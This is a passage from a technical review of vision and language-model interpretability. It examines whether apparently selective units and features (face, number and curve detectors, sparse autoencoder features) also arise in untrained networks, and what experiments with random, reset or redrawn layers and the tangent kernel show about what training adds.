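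On artificial data with known curved features, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each feature's variation, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. The team generated these data from the same assumptions it built into the blocks, so the test favoured the blocks. The results from DINOv3 are more informative and suggest that even a direction can be too narrow to define what a layer is specific to.

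### What unit counts miss, and what searches invent

In the example with terriers, huskies and cars, no unit is a specific detector, yet the layer represents three specific features. Counting selective units can therefore understate what a layer has learned. If networks store the rare features in superposition, the undercount is probably larger in later layers, because a particular breed or vehicle appears in fewer photographs than an edge or a curve.

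Looking for directions instead of units corrects this problem, but it also makes it much easier to find a feature the network hasn't learned. Suppose a layer has 500 units and researchers show the network 500 photographs. If the activations are linearly independent, then for any 50 of the photographs, even 50 chosen at random, some direction outputs 1 for those 50 and 0 for the other 450. That direction would fail as a detector on new photographs, so researchers need to test directions on images they didn't use to find them.

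A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without fitting them to a chosen set of images, but it produces thousands of them, and a researcher can pick the ones that have a convincing description. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on a trained layer in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Researchers have also obtained plausible descriptions from autoencoders applied to untrained networks.

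Gorton's curve features are more convincing than most, because the gaps in the original family showed in advance which orientations were missing, and the autoencoder wasn't trained on the drawn curves. But filling the gaps is easier than it seems, because if two neighbouring curve detectors have broad enough tuning, adding their activations gives a direction that responds most strongly halfway between them. A useful control would compare the autoencoder's features with such sums built from the ten known units. The case for counting the new features as detectors in their own right would be much stronger if later layers responded to them in ways that the sums don't explain.

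## Looking for selective units in untrained networks

A search through thousands of units or directions will find some that look meaningful even if training has contributed nothing. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained network to find out how many. Neuroscientists have done much of this work, using the untrained network as a model of a newborn animal to study whether neurons that respond to faces need visual experience to develop.

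### Face units in random AlexNets

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave 100 copies of AlexNet random weights and searched conv5, the last convolutional layer, for units that prefer faces. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, which gave 43,264 units (256 channels on a 13 by 13 grid). They used 200 greyscale images each of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, and matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and location. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each non-face category (P < 0.001, rank-sum test). The team didn't correct for the number of units tested.

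On average, 250 units per network passed (standard deviation 63). That is 0.58% of the layer, compared with less than 0.05% in each of the first two layers. The number changed little when the team made the random weights much smaller or up to twice as large.

To see how many units would pass by luck, suppose that every unit responded in the same way to all the categories. A test at P < 0.001 would wrongly pick out one unit in 1,000, and half of those would appear to prefer faces:

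43,264 × 0.001 × ½ ≈ 22.

The true figure is lower if a unit had to prefer faces to each category separately. Units in the same channel share a filter, so they don't pass or fail independently. This doesn't change the average of 22, but it makes very high and very low counts more common. If units were independent, nearly every network would have between about 10 and 35 passing units. Shared filters could explain a count of 250 in one unusual network, but not an average of 250 over 100 networks.

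So conv5 does respond differently to these faces than to the other images, but that doesn't make the units face detectors. Two categories can have the same average brightness and contrast and still differ in many ways. A face is roughly an oval with dark patches in predictable places, and some units with random weights will happen to favour that layout. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, which looked for units selective for objects such as beds and monitors, gave objects and backgrounds the same average and spread of pixel values, but this also leaves the layout unchanged.

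The counts for other categories support this. In one analysis, Baek and colleagues found 465 face units, 772 horn units, 107 flower units, 63 chair units and 7 hand units. There is no reason to expect a random network to have a special capacity for horns. The team also concluded that faces may not be special, and that simple, distinctive shapes are more likely to produce selective units. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they found selective units for 39.

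The threshold also admits weak preferences. With 200 images in each category, a unit passes once the probability that a random face excites it more than a random chair exceeds

0.5 + 3.29 · √(401 / (12 · 200 · 200)) ≈ 0.60,

where 0.5 would mean no preference. Many units probably did better than this minimum, since their average selectivity did not differ significantly from that of 158 neurons recorded in monkeys.

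### What the controls exclude

Baek and colleagues tested the units on faces with small patches shuffled and on texforms, distorted images that keep a face's texture but lose its overall shape. The units responded less to both than to intact faces, and no more than to non-face objects. This is good evidence that they don't simply detect a local part such as an eye. They could still respond most to a coarse layout of light and dark, which shuffling also destroys. The units' weaker response to upside-down faces also fits this explanation.

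Faces from four new sets, including computer-generated ones, excited the units more than non-face images did. The units' preference therefore extended beyond the 200 faces used to find them. But the new sets contained only faces, so this test doesn't show whether new kinds of objects would excite the units just as much.

The team also made preferred images for the units. One method searched the output of a generator, a network that produces images, for the image that activated a unit most. The generator was trained on ImageNet, so its images contain shapes and textures from real photographs. A face-like result may come as much from the generator's training as from the untrained unit.

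Reverse correlation avoids this problem. It starts from 2,500 images of light and dark blobs and adds them together, weighting each by how strongly it excites the unit. It then repeats the process 100 times, adding new blobs to the previous result. The resulting images also had a face-like layout, and they matched the original faces better, pixel by pixel, than the preferred images of horn or chair units did. This is evidence that the units prefer something face-shaped, although a unit tuned to a coarse pattern of light and dark would produce the same result.

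Training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no class for them, reduced the total number of face units across the networks compared from 4,267 to 3,561 and made them less selective. When the team added faces as an extra class, the number still fell, but the remaining units became more selective than those in the untrained networks, and a classifier that used them detected faces better. Counting face units alone would therefore have given the wrong impression of what training did.

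### Testing the units on different images

In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) searched networks for selective units the way neuroscientists search brain scans for areas that prefer faces, bodies or scenes. To count as selective, a unit had to respond more to its preferred category than to every other category, with a t-value above 7 in each comparison. The t-value is the difference between two average responses divided by the standard error of that difference.

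All the trained networks they tested had units that passed this test and kept their preference on a separate set of images. None of the 20 untrained networks met the criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. This could mean that none had units for any of the three categories, or only that none had units for all three. The methods section reports only that several untrained networks had no units above the threshold. At a threshold of 3, the researchers found units in untrained networks, but those units' preferences didn't consistently carry over to the separate set of images.

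| | Baek and colleagues | Dipani and Ratan Murty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 100 AlexNets | five copies each of AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer |
| Layers | mainly conv5 | all intermediate layers |
| Preferred categories | mainly faces | faces, bodies and scenes |
| Images per category | 200 | 288, and 144 scrambled images |
| Threshold | P < 0.001 | t > 7, then t > 3 |
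| Weakest preference that passes | about 60% | about 66%, then 57% |
| New images | faces from four sets | faces, bodies, scenes and objects |

Each percentage is the probability that a random image from the preferred category excites the unit more than one from another category. The percentages for the t-values assume that responses follow a bell curve and that both categories have 288 images. By this measure, t > 7 is much stricter than the threshold that Baek and colleagues used, while t > 3 is slightly more lenient. Finding no units at t > 7 is therefore compatible with the earlier study's 250 units per network.

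The two studies conflict more on whether the preferences generalize, and two other groups also found that they don't. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) examined fc6, the first fully connected layer of AlexNet. In an untrained network, 14.6% of the layer's units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The average t-value was 6.6 in the untrained network and 13.4 in the trained one, so many of the untrained units had fairly strong preferences. But those preferences did not carry over to a second set of images that differed in colour and content.

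Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, got the same result for face and scene units in an untrained ResNet-50. In trained networks, units from the earlier layers also failed the test, and only those near the output kept their preferences. This is evidence about later layers in particular, since they differed from both the untrained network and the earlier trained layers.

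Baek and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion because they used a different kind of new image. Suppose a random unit responds strongly to any light oval in the middle of an image. It will prefer new faces to the original hands and chairs, so it will pass a test that changes only the faces. If the new collection also contains clocks and plates, the preference may disappear. A direct test of this explanation would be to show the units from the 2021 study a collection in which every category is new.

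The later studies are strong evidence that training creates more robust selectivity, but they don't show that labels are necessary. Prince and colleagues mainly studied networks trained without labels to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph. Removing all the face units from such a network harmed recognition of different ImageNet classes than removing all the scene units did. Janini and Cichy also used networks trained without labels. Robust face and scene units are therefore evidence that networks adapt to the data, but only weak evidence that they adapt to a labelled task.

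In trained networks, as in untrained ones, which units appear selective for a category can depend on the test images. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that two standard image collections identified very different sets of units in the same networks, even when used to search for the same category.

### Units that prefer a number

The same dispute arose over units that respond most to a particular number of dots. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of the units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet were selective for number, again counting units at each position separately. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) applied the same test to an untrained copy of the network and found that 12.8% of the units were selective.

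Zhang and Wu also showed both networks more images. The original test used seven images for each combination of 16 numbers and three styles, which varied the dots' size, spacing and shape. With 20 images per combination, the share of selective units in the trained network dropped to about 2%, and with 80 it reached zero. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly. They concluded that the original finding came from using too few images.

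However, luck alone can't explain these results. To pass, a unit needed a significant response to number (P < 0.01) and no significant effect of style, either alone or in combination with number. A unit that responded to neither would pass with a probability of about

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 1%,

however many images the researchers used. The original share was nearly ten times that. Adding images makes it easier to detect a small effect of style, which then disqualifies the unit. The better explanation is that the units' responses do vary with number, but also with the size, spacing or shape of the dots. The criterion isn't impossible to meet, because about 60% of the units in a network trained to count dots still passed with 100 images per combination.

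Random weights can produce a preference for a number quite easily. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarizes earlier work that traced such units to weighted sums of units whose activity rises or falls with number. For example, let one unit output ReLU(n − 10) for n dots and another output ReLU(10 − n). A later unit that computes

ReLU(10 − ReLU(n − 10) − ReLU(10 − n))

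outputs 10 for ten dots and 5 for either five or fifteen. Among thousands of random combinations, some will come close to this. Units that simply rise or fall with number need less of a coincidence, which may be why *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that preferences in an untrained network cluster at the smallest and largest numbers. Responses there also varied more than in the trained network.

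*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found number-selective units in both untrained and trained AlexNets, where they made up 7.7% and 5.7% of conv5 respectively. Training sharpened the remaining units' tuning, raising their selectivity index from 0.57 to 0.95. But a linear classifier using the layer's responses could identify which of two pictures had more dots almost equally well in both networks, with 84.5% accuracy in the untrained network and 85.4% in the trained one.

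The difference between the trained and untrained networks appeared when the classifier had to choose the picture with the higher proportion of white dots, but the other picture had more white dots in total. For instance, three white dots out of four is a higher proportion than five out of ten. Accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network, which is no better than guessing, and 60.6% with the trained one.

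Cho and colleagues traced the improvement to how the layer as a whole represents the two quantities. In all twelve models they tested, training increased the angle between the directions that encode number and those that encode proportion, which makes it easier to read one without interference from the other. Counting selective units or using an easy test would have missed this improvement. The angle also grew in networks trained without labels, and even in networks trained only on synthetic images.

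### Plausible explanations of random networks

Methods that don't look for single units can have the same problem. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to a network's answer. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomized. A map that outlines the dog in a photograph may look convincing because the dog is easy to see, even if the network can't recognise dogs. How plausible a map looks is therefore a poor test of whether it explains the network.

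In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both trained and random language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which words in other examples activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks.

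The scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each word's input with new random numbers every time the word appeared. The random networks had evidently preserved structure already in the text. If a word always produces the same input, random layers turn it into a recognisable pattern of activations, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. The description "responds to this word" is then correct, even though the network has learned nothing.

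Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained networks tended to respond to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they had become more abstract. In random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one word or a few. These features resemble the units in Zimmermann and colleagues' untrained ResNet-50, which seemed to depend heavily on colour.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let its directions move only slightly from where they started. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their features were also almost as useful for detecting specific concepts, at 0.69 against 0.72. The comparison can't show whether the layer itself is better than a random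 one, because the language model was trained in every case.

The team also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while reconstructing about 71% of the variation. If vision networks store many rare features, such as particular breeds of dog, autoencoders may miss them even when they reconstruct the data well.

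### Comparing each finding with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. The paper argues that researchers should compare explanations of neural networks with explanations of random ones. They would choose a score, run the whole method on the trained network and on B random copies, and calculate

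p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For a family of curve detectors, the score could be the number of units that pass the drawn-curve tests. If the trained network had ten such units and none of 99 untrained copies had as many, p would be 0.01. There is no need to correct for the number of units searched, because the search through each random copy has just as many chances to succeed.

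The paper applies this test to the language model BERT. A linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance from every layer of the trained model, but no layer did significantly better than its random counterpart, though the advantage grew in later layers. In another model, a linear prediction from the inputs for place names explained about 45% of the variation in location. After those inputs passed through random layers, the prediction still explained about 38%. Predictions from the trained layers explained much more, so comparing trained with random layers separates what the trained layers added from what was already in the input.

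Researchers have compared units in vision networks with untrained networks or with random directions in a trained layer, but not consistently:

| Finding | Random comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How easily new images can be matched to a unit (Zimmermann and colleagues) | untrained ResNet-50 | above chance before training, higher after one pass |
| Matching units in different networks (Dravid and colleagues) | pairs of untrained networks | few matches |
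| Units that match a named concept (Bau and colleagues) | untrained AlexNet, shown but not discussed; random directions | 80% fewer different concepts with random directions |
| Damage from deleting a unit (Zhou and colleagues) | random directions | less damage to the worst-hit class |
| Curve detectors' responses (Cammarata and colleagues) | none | |
| Dog-head circuit (Olah and colleagues) | none | |

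The missing control probably matters less for the curve detectors, because random weights would be very unlikely to produce a whole family of them with matching connections.

The claim that 4b:409 detects dogs' heads needs the control more, because it rests largely on photographs and an optimized image for one unit chosen from many. The face units in random AlexNets also had convincing preferred images. Researchers could test the claim by searching untrained copies of InceptionV1 for their best dog-head units, then showing those units and 4b:409 new photographs of dogs' heads, other animals and round objects. If 4b:409 distinguished the dogs' heads from the other images much better than the best random units did, that would be good evidence that training produced the detector. Repeating the comparison with a network trained on the same photographs without labels would show how much the labels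 contributed.

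## Networks with layers left random or reset

Researchers can test whether a layer needs learned weights by giving it random ones and measuring accuracy. This test doesn't involve interpreting any unit, and a network could lose every recognisable unit and still classify images as well as before. In most of these experiments the random weights are untrained. The exception is the "rainbow" model, which randomly draws new weights from a distribution shaped by training.

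### Random filters with a trained readout

In early experiments, random filters worked almost as well as trained ones. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, tested a layer of random filters followed by pooling and a trained linear classifier. According to *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011), this network recognised 53% of the images in Caltech-101, a small collection of object photographs, and training the filters raised this only to 54.2%.

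Saxe and colleagues explained why random filters might do so well. They studied a unit that applies a filter f across an image patch x, squares the outputs and adds them up. Any patch is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and angles. Let X(k) be the strength of pattern k in the patch and F(k) its strength in the filter. If the filter wraps around at the edges, the unit's activation is proportional to

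Σ |F(k)|² · |X(k)|², summed over all patterns k.

For a patch with a fixed total strength, Σ |X(k)|², the unit's response is largest when the patch contains only the stripe pattern that is strongest in the filter. Shifting the stripes sideways doesn't change |X(k)|, so the unit responds equally wherever they fall. Saxe and colleagues proved that nearly the same holds without the wrapping if the patch is large compared with the filter.

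An untrained unit can therefore have a preferred image that is easy to describe and still not be very specific to it. If the two largest values of |F(k)|² are 5 and 4, the second-best pattern produces 80% of the maximum activation, but a feature visualization would show only the best one.

On NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, random filters with a trained classifier reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for an earlier trained convolutional network and 97.2% for the best method listed. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the best layout reached 53.2% with random filters and 59.5% with trained ones. Training improved every layout that Saxe and colleagues tested, but many trained networks still did worse than random ones with different filter or pooling sizes.

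The gap was much larger on ImageNet, where accuracy in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* fell to near chance with three or more random layers. This was partly because training failed, as the loss of the network with three random layers never converged. The researchers also suggest that random filters had looked good on Caltech-101 because the trained networks overfitted such a small collection. Their own ImageNet network showed little sign of overfitting, reaching 55.2% with up to 1,300 photographs per class and 54.1% with 1,000, but accuracy dropped to 38.4% with 250.

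### Moving layers from one task to another

The same researchers used transfer between tasks to find where features become specialised. They randomly split ImageNet's classes into halves A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added new layers on top and trained only the new layers on B. If the copied features were general, the resulting network should match one trained entirely on B, which had an accuracy of 62.5%.

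As a control, the researchers froze the first n layers of network B, reset the layers above them to random weights, and retrained those upper layers on B's original task. Accuracy dropped when n was between 3 and 6, and most at 4 and 5. Network B's original upper layers would have restored full accuracy, but gradient descent did not find them again. The researchers attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had learned to work together in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone.

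The first two layers transferred from A to B almost perfectly, the third a little less well, and the fourth to seventh noticeably worse. Comparison with the control suggests that lost co-adaptation caused most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation on A caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. The total drop reached about 8 points by layer 7, and 25 points when the researchers put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other. Even then, the transferred layers did better than random ones.

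This is good evidence that the last hidden layers adapt more closely than earlier ones to what the network has to classify. We can't tell from it how much the labels contributed, because the two halves contain different photographs as well as different classes. The control also matters for experiments with frozen random layers, where low accuracy may mean that the other layers failed to learn how to use the random ones. The accuracy is therefore only a lower limit on how useful the random layers could be.

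### Starting values and new random values

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) replaced the weights of one layer at a time in fully trained networks and measured accuracy without retraining. They either restored the random weights the layer had before training or drew new ones from the same distribution. Neither set of weights contains any information about the training images.

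In a network with three fully connected hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting a layer to its starting weights seriously reduced accuracy only when it was the first layer. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, more layers were sensitive to this reset, but the sensitive layers were again near the input and the tolerant ones near the output.

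A plausible reason for the difference is that the other layers adapted to the particular random starting weights during training. Suppose a unit starts with the weights (0.6, −0.8), and the layer below learns to output (0.6, −0.8) for a dog. The unit then outputs 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for dogs without changing its own weights. If we replace its weights with (0.8, 0.6), it outputs 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for dogs.

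A late layer with its starting weights still receives its input from trained layers, so its representation of an image can suit the task even if its own weights have learned nothing useful. The results show that not every layer has to learn, but the later layers of a trained network may still represent images better than those of an untrained one.

ResNets had sensitive layers throughout, not just near the input. Most of a ResNet consists of blocks that compute

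output = x + F(x),

where x is the block's input and F contains its weights. If F(x) is small compared with x, replacing F does little harm. This would explain why the blocks that tolerated their starting values also tolerated new random ones.

Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets with every block except the first in each stage either frozen at its starting values or removed. They reset these blocks only one at a time.

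| ImageNet error rate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 34.7% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| one block reset after training, on average | 38.5% | 33.8% | 32.4% |
| blocks frozen during training | 44.4% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| blocks removed before training | 41.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% |

On ImageNet, the two deeper networks were more than 5 points more accurate with frozen random blocks than with the blocks removed, but ResNet-50 was about 3 points less accurate. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the random blocks help maintain accuracy on ImageNet therefore holds only for the deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, removing the blocks made little difference in the deeper networks, which suggests that those networks had more layers than the task needed.

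Layers that tolerated being reset one at a time generally didn't tolerate being reset together. Zhang and colleagues could reset about half of them at once if they chose carefully, such as by taking every other layer. Testing parts separately, whether by resetting layers or deleting single units, can make a network seem less dependent on its parts than it is. Tolerance also depended on the task. In smaller ResNets, many blocks that could be reset in CIFAR-10 networks were sensitive to resetting in ImageNet networks.

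### Random filters with learned combinations

In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze the spatial filters, those that cover more than one position, at their random starting values and trained everything else. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 35 points of accuracy, while six other networks, including ResNet-50, lost 3 to 8.

The networks that coped well have 1×1 convolutions after their spatial filters. A 1×1 convolution looks at one position at a time and computes weighted sums of the units there. If nothing comes between the two steps, summing the outputs of several filters is the same as applying one filter that is the weighted sum of them. For example, take three arbitrary filters: (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1). Then

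0.6 · (1, 2, 0) − 0.2 · (0, 1, 1) − 0.8 · (2, 0, 1) = (−1, 1, −1),

which is the detector for lone bright pixels from Broderick's slides. The original three filters never changed, but the network now has the detector.

To test this explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper added 1×1 convolutions directly after the spatial filters of ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, and increased the number of filters available for combining. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, from one training run each:

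| Spatial filters available | Frozen at random values | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| usual number, no added combinations | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| usual number, with combinations | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8 times as many | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 times as many | 72.5% | 71.9% |

With enough combinations, the network with random filters almost matched the ordinary trained network. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network did slightly better with frozen filters than with learned ones (91.9% against 91.6%). Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that freezing the filters limits overfitting.

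The 72.5% network keeps its 3×3 filters random but learns how to combine them in a 1×1 layer. A 3×3 filter has nine weights per input channel, so nine times as many random filters as input channels are generally enough to build any filter by combining them. This network has 64 times as many, so the 1×1 layer can produce any filter that ordinary training could. The learned combinations determine what the next units respond to, so it would be misleading to describe the network's features as random.

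As Gavrikov and Keuper increased the filter size up to 9×9, the performance gap between learned filters and combinations of random filters grew, although it closed again with enough combinations. Large learned filters varied mostly near the centre, while combinations of random ones varied equally everywhere and did not reproduce the sharp learned patterns.

### Choosing which random weights to keep

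Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, never changed the value of any weight, even in the last layer. Their program only decided which weights to keep, and set the others to zero. It gives every weight w a score s and keeps a fixed percentage of each layer's weights, those with the highest scores. If the weight connects unit u to unit v, the program updates its score by

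s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z,

where Z is the activation of u, I is the total input to v, L is the loss and α is the step size. The product w · Z is what the connection contributes to v. If that contribution would lower the loss, the score rises. The program also updates the scores of weights it has switched off, so they can return later.

In a random Wide ResNet-50, this procedure found a subnetwork that matched the ImageNet accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 with fewer weights. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that such subnetworks should exist in any sufficiently wide random network. If each of S possible subnetworks had an independent chance q of being good enough, the chance that none was would be (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. The subnetworks share weights, so they aren't independent, but the argument shows why width helps.

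Selecting weights can create a feature detector in much the same way as adjusting them. For example, a curve might pass through seven cells of a random 5×5 grid of weights. Setting the negative weights on the curve and the positive weights off it to zero leaves weights that excite the unit when the input is active along the curve and inhibit it when the input is active elsewhere. The result is a rough curve detector, although every weight is either zero or its starting value.

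There are nearly 2^1,000,000 ways to choose which half of a network's one million weights to keep, so the labels can influence the network by almost one bit per weight through this choice. Although the subnetwork's weights are random, its structure is not, and its features can be as adapted to the task as those of an ordinary trained network. We can't determine from accuracy alone whether its units are specific to features that people would recognise.

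### Redrawing the weights of a trained network

In these experiments, training can still determine what each unit computes, by changing the weights around the random ones or choosing among them. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, asked whether individual units matter at all once a network is wide enough. Their answer starts from how a layer compares images. With d units, weights wᵢ and a nonlinear function σ such as ReLU, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ is

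k(x, x′) = (1/d) Σ σ(wᵢ · x) σ(wᵢ · x′), summed over all d units.

If each unit's weights are drawn independently from one distribution, the similarity between two images in a layer of d units is an average over d random draws. Like the average of many dice rolls, it settles near a fixed value as d grows. That value depends on the distribution and not on the particular draws, so two wide layers drawn from the same distribution can have completely different units and still give nearly the same similarities between images.

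If the inner products of two layers' activations agree for every pair of images, one layer's activations are a rotation of the other's, much like the rotated dog and car units in Bau and colleagues' test. A next layer that worked with the first set of activations will work with the second if its weights are rotated in the same way. In the rainbow model, a trained network is a series of layers, each with random weights drawn from a learned distribution and aligned with the layer before.

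In the simplest version, the distribution is Gaussian and centred on zero, so it is determined by its covariance C, which describes how much the weights vary in each direction of the layer's input. Suppose the input has one coordinate for fur and one for brightness, and the weights on both have a variance of 1 before training. If training raises the variance for fur to 9 and leaves brightness at 1, typical weights on fur become three times as large. Each unit is still a random mixture of fur and brightness, but the layer as a whole now emphasises fur.

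Guth and colleagues tested the model by replacing all the weights in the hidden layers of a trained network:

1. Estimate the covariance of each layer's trained weights.
2. Draw new first-layer weights with the same covariance.
3. Run the training images through the new layer and find the rotation A that best aligns its activations with the original ones.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance to match, giving AᵀCA, and draw new weights from that distribution. Repeat for each later layer.
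5. Either rotate the original classifier to fit the last layer or train a new one.

They used scattering networks, in which the spatial filters are fixed wavelets (small wave patterns at set angles) and training only changes how the network combines channels. At the largest width tested, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Seven-layer scattering network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| trained normally | 92% |
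| hidden weights redrawn, classifier rotated | 85% |
| hidden weights redrawn, classifier retrained | 89% |

The redrawn network keeps none of the original units, but with a new classifier its accuracy is only 3 points lower. Redrawing goes further than Bau and colleagues' reversible rotation because the nonlinear step acts on entirely new combinations.

Guth and colleagues found that training mainly stretched the weights along certain directions of the input, while units kept roughly the same positions relative to one another. Undoing the stretch nearly recovered the starting weights. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues' layers tolerated being reset to their starting values much better than being given new random ones. If training preserves the arrangement of a layer's starting weights, the reset layer still matches the layers above and below it.

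In smaller networks with layers 128 units wide, keeping only about 30 directions of a layer's weights preserved nearly all the accuracy. Guth and colleagues then tried to identify the important directions without labels, by choosing those in which the layer's input varied most. This worked almost as well as using the learned directions in early layers, but less well in deeper ones. They conclude that information from the labels becomes more important with depth. The inputs came from networks trained with labels, so the test isolates only what the labels added at each layer. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that later layers adapt to the task as well as to the images, and it doesn't depend on any unit having a recognisable meaning.

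### How far this conflicts with circuits research

Guth and colleagues conclude that in large enough networks, the relevant information lies in the covariances and not in individual units. This conclusion is reasonable for the wide scattering networks they tested. If it also held for InceptionV1, the curve detectors would be a chance result of one random draw, and another set of units could perform the same function.

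That is doubtful, because the wavelets already respond to edges and stripes at set angles, and the network can't change them. The experiment therefore fixed the spatial arrangement of weights, which is what makes a curve detector specific. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that the spatial filters of ordinary convolutional networks could not come from a single Gaussian distribution. Weights drawn from one would mostly produce blends of many orientations, so a clean family of ten curve detectors would be very unlikely.

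CIFAR-10 is also an easy test. Most methods with fixed features, including the tangent kernel, score below 83% on it, but Guth and colleagues cite one that reached 90% without learning any features. Keeping 89% after a network loses its units therefore doesn't show that specialised units are dispensable on harder tasks. On ImageNet, Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian model inadequate at the widths people normally use. They link this to the specialised units that Olah, Bau and others had reported in ImageNet networks.

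The model's weaker prediction, that activations in different networks agree up to a rotation, did better. In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the mismatch after rotation shrank for most layers as the networks became wider, but in the last few layers it was still about as large as the activations themselves. The evidence for interchangeable units is therefore weakest in the layers that matter most to the dispute, because specialised object detectors are most common there.

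Dravid and colleagues' comparison of vision transformers suggests that both views are partly right. Training seems to produce some of the same units repeatedly, but the share of units with no counterpart grew with network size, and those units could be closer to arbitrary draws.

Researchers could test this in InceptionV1 by redrawing the weights of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b from the layer's covariance and retraining only the layers above. They would then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from redrawing ten other units in the layer. Because retraining sometimes failed in the transfer experiments, they would also need a control that keeps all the original units and retrains the same upper layers.

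## Theories in which hidden features do not change

In the rainbow model, training shapes the distribution that a layer's weights come from, whereas in a fixed-feature theory, training barely changes what the hidden units compute. If such a theory described InceptionV1, the network's curve and dog-head detectors would have to exist before training. Some researchers have therefore used these detectors as evidence against the theory.

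### The tangent kernel

Let w be the list of all the weights in a network, w₀ their starting values, and f(w, x) the output for an image x, such as the score for one class. As long as w stays close to w₀, a first-order expansion is accurate:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + (w − w₀) · ∇f(w₀, x).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. It depends only on the image and the starting weights, so the right-hand side is a linear model. It computes a fixed set of numbers from the image, and training changes only their coefficients.

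Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described training with a function that compares two images:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. With a squared-error loss, a small training step on image x′ with target y′ changes the output for any other image x by

η · K(x, x′) · (y′ − f(w, x′)).

A large K for two images means that correcting the network on one also moves its output for the other. Normally K changes as the weights change. But Jacot and colleagues proved that in fully connected networks with smooth units, as the layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed function and stays constant during training. The network then behaves like kernel regression, which predicts from an image's similarity to the training images, using a fixed measure of similarity.

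A network with one hidden layer shows why. Let

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ vᵢ · aᵢ(x), summed over n ReLU units,

where aᵢ is a unit's activation and each vᵢ starts at +1 or −1. At the start of training, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (average of aᵢ(x) · aᵢ(x′)) + (x · x′) · (share of units active for both images).

Both terms contain averages over all the units. With many units, these averages hardly depend on the random draw. They also change little during training if each unit changes little.

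### Two widths

Suppose every activation for an image starts at 1, and training must raise the output by 1, adjusting only the weights into the hidden units. Gradient descent moves each activation in proportion to its effect on the output, which is vᵢ/√n.

| | 100 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each activation on the output | ±0.1 | ±0.01 |
| Change in each activation | ±0.1 | ±0.01 |
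| Each unit's contribution to the change in output | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total change in output | 1 | 1 |

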